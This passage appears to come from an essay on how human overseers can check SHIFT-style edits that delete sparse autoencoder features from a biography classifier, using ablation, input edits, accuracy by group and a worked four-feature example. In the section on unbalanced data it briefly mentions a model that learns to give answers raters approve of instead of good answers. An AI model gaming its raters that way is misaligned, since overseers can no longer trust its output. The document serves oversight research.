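Editing the input tests a property of the text, while ablation tests the feature that the overseer intends to delete. The overseer should ablate each feature alone and then the whole list together, because redundant features can each seem harmless to remove and features that offset each other can each seem important. The overseer should also choose the list on one part of the data and measure its effect on another, as Guo and colleagues did in comparing ways of choosing features across 28 combinations of model and task. In every combination, sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation. They add that whether a larger effect makes an edit better depends on the goal.

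Testing many features one at a time produces false alarms here too. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that measuring the effect of an intervention doesn't solve this. About three of Pythia's 67 features would show a significant effect at the 5 percent level by chance alone.

The overseer should then draw random lists of the same length from the circuit and compare them with the chosen list. There are 15,180 ways to remove 43 of Gemma's 46 features, and trying a few hundred would show how much better the overseer's choice was than chance. This takes only computing time, but judging the lists properly requires balanced data, because on ambiguous data a list that leaves the pronoun features in place will look excellent.

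None of this shows whether a deletion damaged something besides its target. Karvonen and colleagues designed a test for such damage, called targeted probe perturbation. They train a separate classifier for each of several classes, delete the features most important to one class, and compare the loss of accuracy for that class with the loss for the others. If the features are specific to the class, only that class's classifier gets worse. An overseer could do the same with classifiers for whatever else the model should still recognise. The test needs labelled examples of each, so it would miss damage to an ability that nobody thought to test, such as keeping track of whose job a sentence describes.

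### Accuracy by group and the spuriousness score

If a balanced sample exists, the overseer should measure accuracy separately for male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors. The overseer learns more by measuring after the deletion, again after refitting only the cutoff between the two answers, and again after full retraining. If the deletion only made the classifier favour one answer, refitting the cutoff corrects this. If accuracy stays low even after full retraining, the overseer has probably deleted a needed feature.

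The sample can be small. With 25 male nurses, the margin of error on their accuracy is at most about 20 points. That is enough to distinguish the original Pythia classifier from the retrained one, since their worst-group accuracies were 24 and 89 percent. Measuring an accuracy of around 90 percent to within 3 points would take nearly 400 people per group. Whoever chooses the deletions shouldn't see these results until the list is final, because they may otherwise end up choosing features that suit the people in the sample.

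Kumar and colleagues propose a single number for the remaining dependence on an unwanted concept. Take the examples that go against the correlation in the training data, here male nurses and female professors. Let A be the edited classifier's accuracy on them, and A* the accuracy of a "clean" classifier that doesn't use the concept. The spuriousness score is

ψ = |1 − A/A*|

Kumar and colleagues get a clean classifier by training on examples in which the concept has only one value, such as biographies of women in both professions, where gender can't help because it never varies. A score of 0 means that the edited classifier does as well as the clean one. In artificial text where they could change the concept directly, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing it.

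The published averages from the SHIFT experiment are enough to calculate the score if the oracle replaces the clean classifier. Accuracies are in percent.

| Classifier | Female nurses and male professors | Male nurses and female professors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 99.3 | 24.5 | 0.74 |
| Pythia, SHIFT | 92.5 | 84.5 | 0.10 |
| Pythia, SHIFT and retraining | 95.1 | 91.1 | 0.03 |
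| Gemma, original | 99.6 | 35.8 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, SHIFT | 77.5 | 74.5 | 0.21 |
| Gemma, SHIFT and retraining | 97.4 | 92.6 | 0.02 |

Before retraining, Gemma seems to depend on gender less than Pythia does, because the gap between the two accuracy columns is 3 points for Gemma and 8 for Pythia. Gemma's score is still twice Pythia's because the deletion made Gemma worse at recognising professions in general. A high score can reflect either remaining dependence on gender or a lost ability, so an overseer should report both accuracy columns beside the score.

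The clean classifier is also a questionable standard when the task requires the concept. A cancer model trained only on White patients couldn't have learned that a reported family history means something different for Black patients.

The clean classifiers on which Kumar and colleagues tested removal methods would also be useful for testing overseers. Someone could give overseers a classifier trained only on biographies of women, without telling them so, and see what they delete and how much accuracy the classifier loses. Nobody seems to have tried this with SHIFT.

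### Without a balanced sample

When no balanced sample exists, the overseer can't measure accuracy by group or compute the spuriousness score, but can still run some tests on edited inputs. For example, changing the name and pronouns turns a female nurse's biography into a male nurse's, and the right answer is still "nurse". This tests only the signals that someone thought of and knows how to edit. A classifier that passes may still pick up gender from other wording, as De-Arteaga and colleagues found after deleting names and pronouns.

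The overseer can also check whether each feature is associated with the label, which helps distinguish a shortcut from a suppressor. Joint ablation, which deletes several features together, also works on ambiguous data. If accuracy falls after the deletions and doesn't recover with retraining, the remaining features aren't enough to match the original accuracy, and one of the deleted features may have been needed. But if accuracy stays high, that doesn't show the deleted features were unnecessary, because a single overlooked shortcut is enough to keep it high.

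Someone other than the overseers could also plant a shortcut by adding a harmless marker to most of the nurses' biographies before training, then check whether the overseers find the features that respond to it. This would give an estimate of how often overseers miss shortcuts, although a planted shortcut is probably easier to spot than a natural one.

These checks are least helpful for the case that motivates SHIFT, where a model may have learned to give answers that raters approve of instead of good answers. If a task is too hard for people to judge, nobody can rewrite an answer to make it worse but equally convincing and be sure they have succeeded.

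### Choosing the overseers

Overseers need to know something about language as well as the subject. Marks and colleagues recruited annotators from an online group of machine learning researchers to describe features and rate how interpretable they were. The annotators often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and missed grammatical patterns, such as "plural nouns". An overseer with the same habit would misjudge a feature that distinguishes between the people in a text.

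Some training in causal reasoning seems worthwhile, since people who learned the collider principle did better on the Monty Hall problem. It would also help to ask overseers only for what they are likely to know. Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) follow this rule in *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*, where they estimate how changes to hospital routines would affect patients' length of stay. They argue that experts may judge well how much earlier a patient would see a social worker under a new policy, but not how much earlier the patient would go home, because that depends on many later steps. So the experts supply the causal diagram and the direct effect, and a statistical model is used to estimate the rest. For a model edit, overseers would similarly decide whether gender should count and what affects what in the biographies,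 and the effect of a deletion would be measured by experiment.

The overseer's independence also matters. In the biography experiment, Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves after building the ambiguous set so that gender would be the unwanted signal, so they already knew what to look for. A fairer test would use overseers who had no part in building the classifier and who don't see how much each deletion changes accuracy. *UNMASK* has a comparable safeguard, because the models that write and check the edits come from different companies and the checker isn't given the original label. Outside overseers wouldn't know how the training examples were chosen, so they should be given that rule in writing.

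### Four features in the biography classifier

Suppose the nurse and professor classifier has just four features. Let Y be 1 for a nurse and −1 for a professor.

- P, pronouns, is 1 for women and −1 for men.
- C, women's colleges, is 1 for one woman in four, whatever her profession, and 0 for everyone else.
- L, length, is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the person's gender or profession.
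- H, hospital words, equals Y + L, because nurses' biographies have more such words and so do long biographies.

The classifier answers "nurse" when this score is positive:

score = H − L + 2P + 1.5C

An overseer who reads only the passages would keep H and delete the other three, since length has nothing to do with being a nurse.

To apply the checks, the first overseer starts by writing down that profession and length affect hospital words, that gender affects pronouns and colleges, and that the classifier will read biographies of men and women in both professions. Under these assumptions, hospital words (H) are a mediator, pronouns (P) are irrelevant, and colleges (C) are a proxy for gender. The second overseer agrees about these three features but calls length (L) irrelevant, while the first calls it a suppressor.

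They draw two diagrams. In the first, H counts hospital words, so it rises with length (L). In the second, H is the share of words that concern hospitals, so length doesn't affect it. Deleting P and C is safe under both diagrams, but deleting L is safe only under the second. In the ambiguous set, H rises one for one with L among nurses alone, which rules out the second diagram.

Next they edit some inputs. Changing the pronouns in a typical female nurse's biography lowers the score from 3 to −1, so the answer changes when it shouldn't. Doubling a biography's length with more text of the same kind raises H and L equally and leaves the score unchanged. There is no sign that length is a shortcut, so there is no reason to delete it.

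The ablations give these accuracies, in percent:

| Deleted | Ambiguous set | Male nurses | Female nurses | Male professors | Female professors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| L | 100 | 33 | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| P | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| P and C | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| P, C and L | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

Deleting length (L) alone makes no difference on the ambiguous set, because gender decides every answer there. On the balanced groups, it looks like an improvement because, without L, the score contains uncorrected noise that sometimes outweighs gender by chance. The damage appears only when L is deleted along with P and C. Retraining can't repair it, because a nurse with a medium-length biography and a professor with a long one both have H = 1.

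The unaided overseer might never notice the mistake. Deleting all three features raises worst-group accuracy from 0 to 67 percent, which looks like a success to anyone who doesn't know that 100 percent was possible. But accuracy on the ambiguous set falls from 100 to 67 percent, and the overseer can see this warning even without a balanced set. L has no association with the label, so it can't have been a shortcut by itself, and the overseer should put it back and measure again.

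Unlike a real classifier, the example has no autoencoder error, no mislabelled features, and only two diagrams to choose between. With 67 features, overseers would have to save the checks that take more work for the features they disagree about and those with the largest effects.

### Would someone with the right diagram need the checks?

Someone might object that the procedure is circular, because an overseer will get the checks wrong without the right diagram, and one who can draw that diagram already knows what to delete.

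Okubo concedes the first half for regressions, where the true diagram would determine which sets of controls are acceptable. The diagram would help an overseer less, because even a perfect diagram of the data doesn't show how a particular model works. In the example, knowing everything about nurses and professors wouldn't reveal whether H counts hospital words or measures their share. BERT and RoBERTa relied on different patterns even though they learned from the same data.

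The second half of the objection is too strong. The procedure requires several plausible diagrams, but nobody has to know which one is right. An overseer who wouldn't have thought of length as a suppressor can still recognise the possibility when a colleague draws it, and they can then use the data to rule out one of the diagrams. The input edits and the measurements by group don't depend on a diagram.

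The objection is right about errors that everyone shares. Vossler and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of a correct expert diagram is untestable, and Okubo's simulations show how convincing the results can look when every diagram is wrong. If no overseer suspects a signal, it will be missing from all the diagrams and nobody will edit the inputs to test for it. A balanced sample would catch the signal only if it happened to break that correlation too.

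Anyone who has a balanced sample with thousands of examples should probably train on it instead of deleting features. A sample with only 25 male nurses and 25 female professors may be too small to train a good classifier, but it is large enough to find out whether the overseer has made a serious mistake.
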